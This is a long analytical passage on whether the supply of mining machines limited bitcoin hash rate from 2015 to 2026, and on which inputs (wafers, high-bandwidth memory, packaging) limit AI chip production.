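Cutting λ to a quarter halves the hash rate and doubles the value of each machine, so the combined value of all machines stays the same in this simplified case. With electricity included, the combined value rises, because miners earn the same total reward but spend less on electricity when the network is smaller.

In this model, the long-run growth rate of hash rate doesn't depend on λ. Scarcity permanently lowers the level of hash rate but slows its growth only while the network adjusts. This result assumes that miners buy more machines whenever machines become more valuable, which they can't do if factories are already producing at full capacity. The model therefore suits a market where expansion is slow and costly better than one where output can't increase.

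*U* is also the most a miner would pay for a machine. Bertucci and colleagues leave the purchase price out of their model, but they note that a monopoly manufacturer could charge the full *U*, leaving miners no profit. High hashprice in a shortage may therefore enrich manufacturers more than miners. In Prat and Walter's terms, a higher machine price raises the ceiling on hashprice.

When the price of bitcoin moves at random, the target for *K* changes with it, and hash rate lags behind the target. If miners can buy machines without limit but cannot resell them, hash rate rises immediately whenever the target rises above it, and the model reduces to Prat and Walter's.

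### How long the response takes

In *Economics of Mining Bitcoin*, Ghebali, Muntha and Wu (2019) compared hash rate with earlier bitcoin prices and put the delay at about 200 days. Between January 2015 and January 2019, the correlation was strongest at a delay of around 250 days, while a regression that also used the hash rate of four large mining pools worked best at 175 days.

These figures are imprecise because price and hash rate both climbed steeply over those years, and two rising series correlate well at almost any delay. But a lag of several months fits the events of 2018. Hash rate rose from about 30 EH/s in May to 40 EH/s in November, even though bitcoin's price was falling and, by their estimate, mining had stopped being profitable. Miners had presumably ordered many of the added machines earlier, when the price was higher. A rising hash rate is therefore weak evidence that miners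 want more machines now.

Ghebali and colleagues also found a shorter lag when they looked only at January 2016 to March 2018, and suggested that the 2017 boom had pushed miners to install machines faster. If factories had been the bottleneck, the boom should have lengthened the lag. However, this period ends only about three months after bitcoin's price peaked in December 2017, so it excludes most of the delayed response to that peak, and that alone could make the lag look short.

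Lasi and Saul arrived at a much longer delay and blamed it on scarce machines. Each day, their model subtracts the network's electricity bill from miners' revenue and calculates how much more hash rate the surplus could power. Miners close this shortfall gradually, adding a daily amount equal to the shortfall divided by an adjustment time. A single adjustment time of 1,112 days fitted the history poorly, so they used 1,482 days until about May 2019 and 264 days from then until March 2020. They took the long first delay as a sign that miners had wanted far more machines than anyone could supply. From the 5.6-fold drop, they suggested that manufacturers kept shipping about as many machines as before when more powerful models arrived in 2019.

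The first problem is that the shortfall leaves out the cost of machines. If revenue is twice the electricity bill, the network has room to double in the model. But if the surplus only just covers the cost of the machines already running, no sensible miner would buy more, even if plenty were for sale. In the model, that decision not to buy would look like slow delivery.

Machine costs were far too large to leave out. Ghebali and colleagues estimated that from 2014 to early 2019 miners spent about $4.6 billion on hardware and $3.1 billion on electricity and other running costs. Prat and Walter likewise concluded in their published paper, *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (2021), that a significant share of mining rewards went into equipment. A four-year delay is also hard to reconcile with a lag of several months between price and hash rate, unless miners were aiming for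 much less hash rate than Lasi and Saul assumed.

Nothing in the model causes the drop in 2019, and the second period lasts only 323 days, not much longer than the delay that Lasi and Saul fitted to it. They also held the energy efficiency of new machines at its December 2015 level through the end of the data, so the better machines of 2019 could affect the result only through the adjustment time.

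A fixed number of deliveries also doesn't match the model, in which the hash rate added depends on the shortfall. If additions were fixed, dividing the shortfall by them would give a delay that lengthens whenever bitcoin's price rises and shortens whenever it falls. The shortfall was shrinking toward zero in late 2019, which by itself would have made the delay look shorter. Manufacturers may have shipped the same number of machines before and after, but showing this would take shipment records.

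### A ceiling that failed in 2021

Hash rate can never fall in Prat and Walter's main model, but actual hash rate fell sharply in late 2018 and again in 2021. In *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption*, Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021) added an exit option, so miners retire machines when expected revenue no longer covers running costs. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that miners retire the same fraction of old and new machines, though in reality the old ones would go first. A further version adds "impetuous" miners, who join at a steady rate whatever the price.

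Dai and colleagues fitted all three versions to 20 months of data and predicted the next three months. They did this five times, with the last forecast ending in August 2021. Judging by their reported error scores, Prat and Walter's rule was off by about 40% on a typical day from May to August 2020, and by about 160% from November 2020 to February 2021. A forecast can be off by more than 100% only if it is too high, so the rule predicted far more hash rate than miners managed to add. Including the exit option hardly reduced the error in those months. The version with impetuous miners reduced it to about 80%, and in the following three months reduced it from about 155% to 27%.

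Dai and colleagues attribute the excess in early 2021 to a shortage of machines and late deliveries after bitcoin's price rose very fast. The fitted numbers support this explanation. Under Prat and Walter's rule, hash rate grows with miners' revenue plus hardware progress. When the data included early 2021, the best fit set *a*, the rate of hardware progress, to zero, although Bitmain's prices had been falling at a rate of about 0.26 a year. Revenue had soared and hash rate had not kept up, so the fit could narrow the gap between predicted and actual hash rate only by removing hardware progress. Hashprice had also gone above the old ceiling and stayed there, which free entry should have prevented.

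The success of the model with impetuous miners is harder to interpret. Some of it must come from the model's additional adjustable parameters. Machines that miners ordered months earlier would also arrive steadily whatever the current price, so the extra term may reflect a backlog of orders rather than impetuous behavior.

### Telling scarce machines from weak demand

Slow growth in hash rate therefore doesn't show whether hardware supply is the limit. With a flat reward, hash rate in both Prat and Walter's model and that of Bertucci and colleagues eventually grows at the pace of hardware progress. It also grows at that pace when factories can't raise the number of machines they make. Distinguishing between these cases requires data on machine prices and waiting times.

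A high hashprice (revenue per unit of hash rate) means that another machine would earn well, but does not by itself show that machand supply is limited. Hashprice also rises whenever bitcoin's price does, and stays high until more machines arrive, even if factories have spare capacity. According to a dashboard analysis cited by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 in *比特幣礦工10月收入12.15億美元創11個月高 算力價格卻月減逾17%* (2026), bitcoin's price explains about 77% of the changes in hashprice since the April 2024 halving.

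Warren's *Notes on Mining and ASICs Markets* describes how the price of mining machines depends on manufacturing capacity. If competing manufacturers can make more machines than miners want, they undercut each other until machines sell at close to cost. If capacity is very tight, they sell everything they make at the price where demand matches their output. In between, prices may never settle, because each manufacturer can gain by raising its price when the others are nearly sold out and by undercutting them when they aren't. Efficient machines can also be scarce while inefficient ones are plentiful.

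A high machine price can also come from a lack of competition. In one of Warren's numerical examples, machines cost 1 to make, and a monopolist with unlimited capacity charges 5.42 and sells about 25 of them. If it could make only 10, it could charge 8.67 with the same demand. Both prices are far above cost, but another factory would increase the monopolist's sales only in the second case. In the first case, the monopolist's pricing limits supply, because buyers would take more machines at a lower price that still covered the cost of making them. Bitmain holds 82% of the market, so its pricing could realistically be limiting supply in this way.

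Waiting times help to distinguish a shortage of machines from monopoly pricing, because a monopolist with spare capacity has no reason to keep paying customers waiting. They also help to distinguish it from a shortage of sites. If miners have nowhere to plug machines in, hashprice can stay high while unsold machines pile up and get cheaper.

| What holds back hash rate | Hashprice | Price of machines | Wait for delivery |
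|---|---|---|---|
| Factories at full capacity | High for months | Far above production cost | Long |
| A dominant manufacturer with spare capacity | Somewhat high | Well above production cost | Short |
| Too few sites or too little power | High for months | Close to production cost | Short |
| A flat or falling reward | Low or falling | Close to production cost | Short |

High hashprice, machine prices far above production cost and long waits for delivery are together strong evidence of a supply limit. Short waits don't rule one out, because a manufacturer can eliminate the queue by raising its price far enough, even while the shortage continues. Production costs are rarely public, so analysts may have to estimate them from manufacturers' profit margins.

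By this test, mining in late 2026 is limited by demand for machines. 品傳媒 reported that hashprice fell from $40.24 to $33.18 per PH/s per day during October, and by early December it was below $20. At a hashprice of $19.04 and an electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, an S21 XP earns about $280 a year after paying for electricity. Few miners would expand on those terms, even if manufacturers sold machines at cost.

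Some miners still buy machines, mainly to replace old ones. NewsBTC's *PowerCompute Orders 600 New Bitcoin Miners as Higher Output Meets Lower Revenue* (2026) describes a mining company that ordered 600 replacements after its quarterly revenue fell, aiming for 10% more hash rate. In the model of Bertucci and colleagues, miners likewise keep buying machines when the reward is flat, to make up for those that technical progress has made outdated.

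## What hash rate did during and after the machine shortage of 2021

From late 2020 to May 2021, miners wanted far more machines than they could get. Hash rate fell by more than half when China banned mining, recovered within months, grew sixfold between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, and has not grown since. Factories were the main limit only during the shortage, even though the yearly figures for 2023 to 2025 look most like the result of a supply limit.

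### Hash rate year by year

| End of | Hash rate (EH/s) | Change during the year (EH/s) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.74 | | |
| 2016 | 2.2 | +1.5 | 199% |
| 2017 | 14 | +12 | about 530% |
| 2018 | 39 | +25 | 178% |
| 2019 | 100 | +61 | 156% |
| 2020 | 133 | +33 | 33% |
| 2021 | 171 | +38 | 28% |
| 2022 | 253 | +82 | 48% |
| 2023 | 504 | +251 | 99% |
| 2024 | 787 | +283 | 56% |
| 2025 | 1,061 | +274 | 35% |
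| November 27, 2026 | 1,039 | −22 | −2% |

The early figures are the roughest. The first two come from Lopp's *Bitcoin*, a review of 2016, and the third from Lopp's *What the Data Tells Us About Bitcoin in 2017*. The levels for 2018 and 2019 are based on Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin's 'Difficult' Past*, which lists how much bitcoin income a machine lost each year to rising difficulty. A loss of 64% in 2018, for example, means that difficulty rose 2.8-fold. The 2018 level is calculated forward from 2017 and the 2019 level backward from 2020. Together they give growth of 156% in 2019, while the magazine's figure for that year implies 124%.

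For 2020, Spark's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment History* lists a difficulty of 18.6 trillion, or 133 EH/s. Harper and Vera's *2021 Year-End Report* puts hash rate at 171 EH/s a year later but reports growth of only 17%, which would mean a starting level of 146 EH/s, not 133. The 2022 figure follows from the difficulty in Bitcoin's ledger at the end of that year, about 35.4 trillion. Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin's Computing Power May Hit a Major Milestone Long Before Next Halving* (2025) gives the 2024 level and that year's growth of 56%, from which the 2023 level follows. The 2025 level is from D-Central's *Bitcoin Difficulty History*, and the November 2026 level is from BTC Mining Markets.

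Over the decade to 2025, the multiple by which hash rate grew each year varied less than the amount added. The largest yearly addition was about 190 times the smallest, while the largest multiple (6.3) was about five times the smallest (1.28). But the multiples tended to fall, so no single exponential rate fits the decade.

From 2023 to 2025, hash rate grew almost linearly. Net additions stayed between 251 and 283 EH/s a year, while the annual growth rate fell from 99% to 35%. Factories making a fixed amount of hash rate each year would produce the same pattern. However, this is only three years of data, and each year's net figure combines new machines, retired machines and old ones that owners switched back on.

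There is little sign that machine production limited hash rate for long in the years before the shortage. Bitcoin's price rose about twentyfold in 2017, and hash rate followed. In 2018 the price fell 80%, yet hash rate nearly tripled. Bitcoin Magazine attributes this growth to better hardware, since machines became almost twice as efficient that year, although miners had also ordered many machines before the crash. The mining reward and the pace of hardware progress seem to have limited hash rate, as in the free-entry models.

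### Too few machines

In September 2020 the mining reward clearly limited hash rate. The halving in May had cut the subsidy, and hashprice was about $70 per PH/s per day, very low for the time. Harper and Vera recall that in 2020 owners sold the Antminer S9, the standard machine of the previous boom, for the price of a cheap meal or gave it away.

Bitcoin then rose from around $19,000 in mid-December 2020 to above $60,000 in April 2021. Hashprice had tripled to $210 by New Year and reached about $410 in the spring. The Block's *Spot bitcoin mining hardware prices are lagging behind BTC's rally* (2021) reports that sellers had begun to run out of machines in late 2020, both for immediate sale and for future delivery.

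Manufacturers could not respond quickly because the whole electronics industry was short of chips. The mining consultant nicosmid, in *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn't Power. It's Silicon*, says that the price of the newest machines rose from roughly $30 per terahash at launch to $80–100 or more within months, and that delivery times grew from weeks to six months or longer. In nicosmid's account, demand started the shortage and the weak supply chain prolonged it for several quarters.

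Old machines rose in price even faster than new ones. According to Harper and Vera, the average S9 went from $242 in January 2021 to $594 in March, while the much newer S19 went from $8,427 to $11,851. This was partly because efficiency matters less when hashprice is high. But buyers would have had little reason to pay two and a half times the January price for an S9, which had been nearly worthless a few months before, if they could have bought an S19 promptly at a normal price.

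Hash rate grew during the shortage. Difficulty rose from 18.6 trillion at the end of 2020 to a peak of 25.05 trillion in May, gaining 35% in under five months, more than in all of 2020. Some of that growth came from old machines being switched back on, since S9s made up 25–30% of active machines for most of 2021. But bitcoin's price roughly doubled between New Year and April, on top of its rise in late 2020, so hash rate was still far below what miners would have paid to build. That gap explains the forecast errors of about 160% that Dai and colleagues found for that winter.

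High hashprice, expensive machines and long waits all suggest that the supply of machines limited hash rate in these months. The long waits also make monopoly pricing an unlikely explanation for the high machine prices.

### Too few places to plug them in

China had about half to two-thirds of the world's hash rate when its government began shutting down mines in May 2021. Hashrate Index's *Quarter 3 Report* (2021) puts the peak that month at 190 EH/s and the low in late June at 69 EH/s, a fall of 63% on a seven-day average. On June 27, blocks took 23 minutes on average instead of ten. The difficulty dropped four times in a row, and the cut of 27.94% on July 3 is still the largest ever.

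The ban raised the earnings of machines that were still running and lowered the price of machines for sale. One EH/s of hash rate earned five or six bitcoins a day before the ban and nine or ten shortly afterward, the most it had earned that year. Meanwhile, Chinese owners sold machines they could no longer use, and the price of the newest models fell from $119 per terahash in the spring to $62.

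Miners outside China could not take full advantage of this because they had run out of rack space (shelves in a building with power and cooling). Hashrate Index described power as abundant, but there were too few finished buildings, and much of the new space would not open until the first half of 2022. The Block reported that by August, companies in North America were building or planning sites with nearly 3 gigawatts of capacity. That would power about 100 EH/s of machines as efficient as the S19 Pro, slightly less than the 121 EH/s that had disappeared between May and June.

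The lack of space showed in machine prices. A machine that arrives in four months normally sells for less than one available today, because the buyer loses four months of income. In June, July and August 2021, the later machine sold for more. Harper and Vera took this as a sign that the Chinese sales had pushed immediate prices below fair value. A shortage of racks would have the same effect, because a machine delivered in July earns nothing if it has to stay in a warehouse until winter.

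The shortage of space and power for mining machines lasted into the autumn. In October hashprice returned to its April peak of about $410, but an average S19 cost $10,317, 10% less than in April. In November bitcoin set a record near $69,000 while machine prices were still 15–20% below their spring highs. Ethan Vera of Luxor told The Block that many mining companies had machines waiting in warehouses and were spending their money on buildings and future orders instead. Zach Bradford, who ran the mining company CleanSpark, said some buyers had no power at all and had to either resell their machines or wait.

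From June 2021, sites replaced machines as the main limit. The evidence is less clear than for the spring, because a shortage of sites alone should have pushed machine prices down toward production cost, but at $100 per terahash they were still more than three times the launch price. Buyers were probably paying for the income they expected once their buildings were ready. Chips were also still short, and Harper and Vera expected machines to become the main shortage again in 2022, leaving plenty of racks empty.

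Hash rate recovered quickly, reaching 140 EH/s by the end of September and setting a new record in December. Restoring capacity was much easier than building it from nothing because most of the machines already existed.

### Shipments in the boom and the glut

Customs data offer a rare count of machines that does not depend on hash rate. *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), uses data on exports from mainland China and re-exports from Hong Kong from January 2018 to August 2023. For the two product codes most likely to cover complete mining machines, it presents one index that tracks the number of units and another that tracks their dollar value, both with the 2018 average set to 100.

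From 2018 to 2020 the number of units stayed near 100, while the value fell as machines got cheaper. During the boom the 12-month average number of units rose to about 125 by early 2022, and the value rose more. From late 2022 both fell back toward their earlier levels. Total Chinese exports had picked up sooner, in mid-2020, and stayed high afterward, so the boom in mining machines, which followed the price of bitcoin, was more than a general recovery from the pandemic.

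Units increased by only 25% even though machine prices had roughly tripled, which suggests that manufacturers could not make many more machines however much buyers offered. But the index measures factory output only loosely, so this is not strong evidence of a supply limit.

The product codes also cover ordinary computers, which would make a surge in exports of mining machines look smaller. Machines that Chinese miners bought at home did not count as exports, so the ban could raise exports without any increase in production, and used machines leaving China may have raised them further. Factories also moved abroad after the ban. Harper and Vera estimated that Bitmain had 55% of its manufacturing capacity in Malaysia by the end of 2021, and shipments from there would not appear in Chinese data. Exports may therefore have risen more than output during the boom and fallen more than output afterward.

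Demand did collapse as Bitcoin fell from its November 2021 record to below $17,000 by the end of 2022. Hash rate still grew 48% in 2022, and the 82 EH/s gain was more than twice that of 2021. Miners had ordered much of the new hardware during the boom. Marathon, now called MARA, had placed a record $879 million order for Bitmain's S19 XP, which was not due to ship until the third quarter of 2022. Blockware Solutions' *Why the 2020s will be a Golden Age for Bitcoin Mining* estimated that listed companies alone would add at least 56.5 EH/s from orders they had already placed, two-thirds of what the network gained in 2022.

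Machines that miners had ordered at shortage prices thus kept arriving and reducing everyone's income after the reason for buying them had gone.

Factories could probably have supplied more hash rate in 2022 than the network added. Harper and Vera quote an estimate from the investment firm Viridi Funds that manufacturers would make machines worth 9.5 to 15.5 EH/s a month, or 114 to 186 EH/s over the year. (The quoted total of 115,000 to 175,000 machines a month is 20,000 higher at both ends than the sum of the figures for each manufacturer, but the hash rate matches the correct sum.) Even the low end is well above the 82 EH/s that the network gained. Retired S9s explain some of the difference, and manufacturers may have cut production as orders dried up, but either way the mining reward was again limiting growth.

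### A straight line without a shortage

Hash rate doubled in 2023, and part of the reason must be that newer machines were much faster. The S19 XP made 140 TH/s, ten times as much as the S9. At 140 TH/s each, Viridi's range of 95,000 to 155,000 machines a month would add 160 to 260 EH/s a year, and the network gained 251 EH/s in 2023. A steady monthly number of better machines could therefore account for the increase, though new sites and returning machines probably contributed.

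Hash rate grew by almost equal amounts in the next two years, even though machines kept improving. Adding the 251 EH/s of 2023 would take about 1.8 million S19 XPs, while adding the 274 EH/s of 2025 would take only about 1 million S21 XPs, at 270 TH/s each. Miners bought a mix of models and retired old ones, so these figures are not actual sales. Still, similar additions from better machines mean that miners were adding fewer machines, which a limit on factory capacity would not normally cause, unless they were also retiring more old ones.

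Hash rate passed 1 ZH/s on a seven-day average in September 2025. Hashrate Index's *2025 Bitcoin Mining Year in Review* notes that hashprice fell to record lows that year, although bitcoin hit a record $124,485. Even that price did not make mining lucrative, because so many machines were running and the subsidy had halved again in April 2024.

Miners also had old machines in reserve. ForkLog reports that after bitcoin's rally in November 2024, owners brought back the Whatsminer M32, a 2020 model that uses about 50 J/TH. The share of S9s, which use about 93 J/TH, also rose during 2025. Together the two models produced around 15% of the network's hash rate, or roughly 150 EH/s. It is unclear how much of that had been idle, but some of the growth in 2025 needed no new hardware.

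Growth ended that autumn. Difficulty peaked on October 29, 2025, at the equivalent of 1,116.5 EH/s, then fell at three adjustments in a row. In *Why is Bitcoin Mining Hashrate Falling?*, Harper, Thomson and colleagues give three causes for the decline. Bitcoin had dropped to about $86,000, a cold snap had made electricity more expensive in North America, and from about December 13 government inspections had led to widespread shutdowns in Xinjiang, where some mining had survived the Chinese ban. They considered the fall in bitcoin's price the most important. Hashprice was about $37, and at five cents per kilowatt-hour a common older machine, the S19j Pro, needed a hashprice of $35.40 to cover its electricity.

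### Low income and expensive power in 2026

Hash rate was roughly flat in 2026. Newhedge's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Estimator* lists twenty adjustments from January 22 to October 16, ten up and ten down. In 2017, 23 of 27 adjustments were upward. At its lowest point, in mid-June, the difficulty implied 894 EH/s, a fifth below the record. On November 27, difficulty was 2.8% lower than on the same date in 2025, a comparison that removes most seasonal effects. By then, the time since the last record had exceeded the previous longest gap, which EconoTimes puts at 364 days after the crash of 2011. The gap after the Chinese ban was 253 days.

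The number of machines running varied from week to week with the availability and price of electricity. A winter storm in the United States forced miners offline, and the difficulty dropped 11.16% on February 7. It rose 14.73% twelve days later, so the machines had only been switched off. Difficulty also fell in November. CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) linked that drop to the falling price of bitcoin, while Hashrate Index attributed it to evening power prices in Texas. The quick rebound favors the electricity explanation, because miners switched back on while hashprice was still falling.

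AI companies have also made power sites more valuable for uses other than mining. EconoTimes reports that Core Scientific, once one of the largest American miners, plans to end its own mining by December 31, 2026. Keel Infrastructure stopped mining at its American sites in the second quarter and wants to convert a site in Québec. When a company stops mining at a site, its machines must go to another site or shut down, even if they still work.

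The mining reward explains the limit on hash rate better than electricity does. If a shortage of sites were the only constraint, hashprice would have stayed high, as it did in late 2021, but it fell to record lows. AI tenants can outbid miners for sites largely because mining earns so little. Cheaper power would keep more of the existing machines running, but at a hashprice of $19 few miners could justify buying new ones.

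### How the forecasts turned out

Blockware Solutions, which sells mining machines and hosting, argued at the end of 2021 that very fast growth was over. By its figures, hash rate had grown only 37% and 32% in the previous two years. Blockware expected slower growth to continue because new machines were no longer improving as dramatically and new sources of cheap electricity take years to build. It also predicted that machines customers bought at the time would hold their value, and that the S19 might stay competitive until 2030.

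The forecast was right that growth of 500% a year would not return, but growth picked up to 48% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. Blockware had treated the slow growth of 2020 and 2021 as a lasting trend, when a halving, a chip shortage and a ban had held back growth in those years. Anyone who bought an S19 on this advice did badly. A terahash earned 530 satoshis a day at the end of 2021 (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) and 43 in late November 2026. The sixfold rise in hash rate cut that income to about a sixth, and the halving of April 2024 cut it in half again. In early December, an S19 could cover its electricity only if power cost less than about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

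Other forecasters mostly assumed that bitcoin's price trend would continue. In October 2021 Hashrate Index expected the year to end with 185 EH/s, record machine prices and a hashprice above $500. It ended with 171 EH/s, machines at $103 per terahash, down from $119 in the spring, and a hashprice of $250. For 2022, Harper and Vera predicted that hash rate would pass 250 EH/s and might reach 320, and it ended at the bottom of that range. In January 2025 cryptonewz calculated that "conservative" growth of 20% a year would bring the network to 1 ZH/s by 2027, but the network reached that level about nine months after the forecast.

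Traders' predictions were no better when growth stopped. In December 2025, contracts on Luxor's forward market, where miners sell future hash rate, implied that the network's hash rate would stay flat until February and then grow into the spring. Instead, mining difficulty in mid-June 2026 was 16% below its level at Christmas.

In a public exchange in January 2026, Jeff Ross, who runs the investment firm Vailshire Capital Management, predicted that hash rate could skyrocket because American tax law again let companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year. He expected miners to buy machines to avoid tax on their profits. *Bitcoin Hashrate Expected to Follow Moore's Law by Top Industry Analyst* reports that Bob Burnett of Barefoot Mining replied that miners could not get enough electricity, with waits for a grid connection in places like Texas now years long. Burnett expected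 hash rate to grow at about the pace of Moore's law.

So far Ross has been wrong. A tax deduction is worth most to a company with large profits, and the fall in hashprice left miners with little profit to deduct from. Burnett was right that there would be no surge, but the network was at 1,039 EH/s in late November, when growth at the pace of Moore's law would have taken it to about 1,460. Scarce grid connections could explain why miners added few machines, but not why so many machines that were already connected became unprofitable.

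### Mining chips in the queue behind AI

Mining machines were plentiful in 2026, but mining-chip designers were in a weaker position to secure factory capacity. nicosmid, citing the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia, reports that demand from Apple, Nvidia and other large customers is heavily straining TSMC's most advanced production lines. These lines use processes of 3 nanometers and below, and newer processes like these generally give more computing per joule. The large customers sign multi-year wafer agreements. A mining-chip designer orders less, and its orders rise and fall with bitcoin, so a foundry that can already sell everything it makes has little reason to favor it.

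Bitmain and Bitdeer depend on TSMC to make their chips, while MicroBT and Canaan now rely on Samsung, which has more trouble making the most advanced ones. Switching foundries is slow because each has its own design rules. nicosmid estimates that moving a chip from one to the other takes 12 to 18 months of engineering, sometimes longer, and may make the chip less efficient.

Some designers of mining machines are leaving the business. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* explains that slower progress in chip manufacturing gave newcomers a chance to catch up with Bitmain, and lists Block, Auradine and Bitdeer among those that tried from 2022. Auradine has since renamed itself Velaura AI and turned to technology for AI chips. nicosmid thinks weak demand for mining machines probably drove the change, but adds that a foundry short of capacity may give an AI company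 higher priority.

Wafer supply was not limiting hash rate in 2026. Even Bitmain and MicroBT had unsold machines, and miners were putting off purchases. The models on sale also don't use the most crowded production lines. Bitmain's S21 series uses a 5-nanometer process, and Bitdeer's machines use a 4-nanometer one. Wafer supply matters more for the next generation of machines. In nicosmid's example, if Bitmain cannot get enough advanced wafers, the successor to a 19 J/TH machine might use 16 J/TH instead of 10. Miners would then have less reason to replace their machines, and hash rate per machine would grow more slowly even if the number of machines did not change.

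A sudden recovery in bitcoin's price would be the real test of whether hardware supply limits hash rate. Miners could first switch on idle machines and buy unsold stock, neither of which requires new chips. After that, they would depend on wafers that chip designers had ordered months earlier, when demand for mining machines was very low, and this time the designers would be competing with AI companies for any extra foundry capacity.

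## Which inputs limit the production of AI chips

In 2026, buyers wanted more AI chips than factories could make, as they had with mining machines in early 2021. TSMC told investors in October that demand still exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). How long such a shortage lasts depends on which input is scarcest, because some inputs take months to expand and others take years.

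### What a gigawatt of AI chips requires

AI companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity their servers draw, in gigawatts. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says that one gigawatt of systems built around Nvidia's Rubin chip requires about 55,000 wafers from a 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from a 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers.

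Let *W* be the 3-nanometer wafers available for AI in a year, *M* the memory wafers, and *P* the packaging capacity, counted in gigawatts of finished accelerators. Leaving out the few 5-nanometer wafers, the year's output in gigawatts is

the smallest of *W*/55,000, *M*/170,000 and *P*.

Economists call AI chip production a fixed-proportions process because extra supply of one input can't make up for a shortage of another. An electricity shortage stops owners from running chips but doesn't stop factories from making them.

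The proportions of these inputs are hard to change because the obvious substitutes work badly. Ordinary memory is easier to make than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it is far slower. By Patel's figures, one stack of the latest version, HBM4, transfers roughly 2.5 terabytes a second over 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second. Ordinary memory along the same stretch of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, and would leave the processor idle most of the time.

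Older chip factories are a poor substitute too. Nvidia could put a modern design on 7-nanometer wafers, but each chip would do less, so owners would have to spread a large AI model over more of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks, so splitting a model over more chips wastes time moving data. Patel thinks buyers might still resort to old factories if they got desperate enough.

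New chip designs change the proportions of inputs needed, and recent ones have made the memory shortage worse. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, also from SemiAnalysis, report that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips carry 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and that Rubin Ultra will carry about four times as much as Rubin. Enough memory for a million chips of one generation may therefore supply only a few hundred thousand of a later one.

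### How the limit moved

In 2023, advanced packaging was the first bottleneck of the AI boom. In 2024 and 2025, the main worry was a shortage of electricity and finished buildings. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered the industry "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", short of both advanced processor wafers and memory.

Epoch AI instead inferred that memory and packaging were the main limits in 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, since a shortage of memory and packaging can limit how many accelerators factories finish at the same time as a shortage of electricity and buildings limits how many of those accelerators can run.

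Patel explains the order of the bottlenecks by how long each takes to fix. Companies cleared the quick ones first, which left slower ones such as chip factories. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, and packaging is much simpler than making chips, but a chip factory takes two to three years to build.

For several years, AI companies could also get wafers and memory without waiting for new factories, because they could take over capacity that had served phones and PCs. Packaging and data centers had no such reserve and had to grow almost from nothing. Some of the wafer reserve was still left in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones and ordinary processors took about 40% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output that year, although they expect most of that share to go to AI in 2027. Patel therefore slightly overstates the shortage in thinking that the reserve of wafers and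 memory has already run out, a view based on Nvidia having become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

### Three-nanometer wafers

TSMC's 3-nanometer lines mainly made chips for phones and PCs until 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main accelerators to them at about the same time. Many of the processors and networking chips in the same servers moved too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI took just under 60% of the lines' output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

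They also put phone makers' share at 437,000 wafers in 2026. If phones and ordinary processors together took 40%, total output must have been at least about 1.1 million wafers. AI's 60% would then be enough for 12 gigawatts or more, at Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. AI's total was higher because this estimate leaves out Blackwell chips, which use an older process and which Nvidia was still shipping in greater numbers than Rubins.

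Chiam and colleagues calculated that if weak phone sales freed a quarter of the phone makers' 3-nanometer wafers, those wafers would yield about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. By Patel's proportions, that is about two gigawatts and would also require about 340,000 memory wafers, without which the freed processor wafers would add no AI compute.

TSMC already gets most of the output it can from its existing production lines. The *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists fuller use of its factories among the reasons for a higher profit margin at the end of 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3-nanometer lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some production steps to other factories. To produce much more, TSMC needs more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house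 chip-making tools. Chiam and colleagues did not expect it to catch up with demand for two years.

TSMC was slow to start building. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Two of them will add capacity for 3-nanometer wafers. The building for a second factory in Arizona is finished, and production should start there in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of the original plan. An additional factory in Tainan, which TSMC announced in October, should start production in the first half of 2028.

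박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. At 7% a year, capacity takes about a decade to double. TSMC now plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced processes, so the supply of wafers for AI can grow considerably faster than total capacity, but the company has rarely expanded quickly.

### Packaging that keeps pace with the wafers

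CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, was still in short supply in March 2026, but Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing. TSMC plans its packaging lines around the wafers it expects to have, because any surplus lines would stand idle. If suppliers match every other input to the scarcest one in this way, every input will look fully booked from the outside, so a full packaging line doesn't prove that packaging is the bottleneck.

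TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of how fast packaging is growing. Management said in January that packaging made up slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025 and would make up a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of the earnings call. TSMC has since raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 to about 44%. If both forecasts hold, packaging revenue will grow by roughly two-thirds or more in 2026. Some of that growth may come from higher prices or more elaborate packages, so the number of packages will probably grow less.

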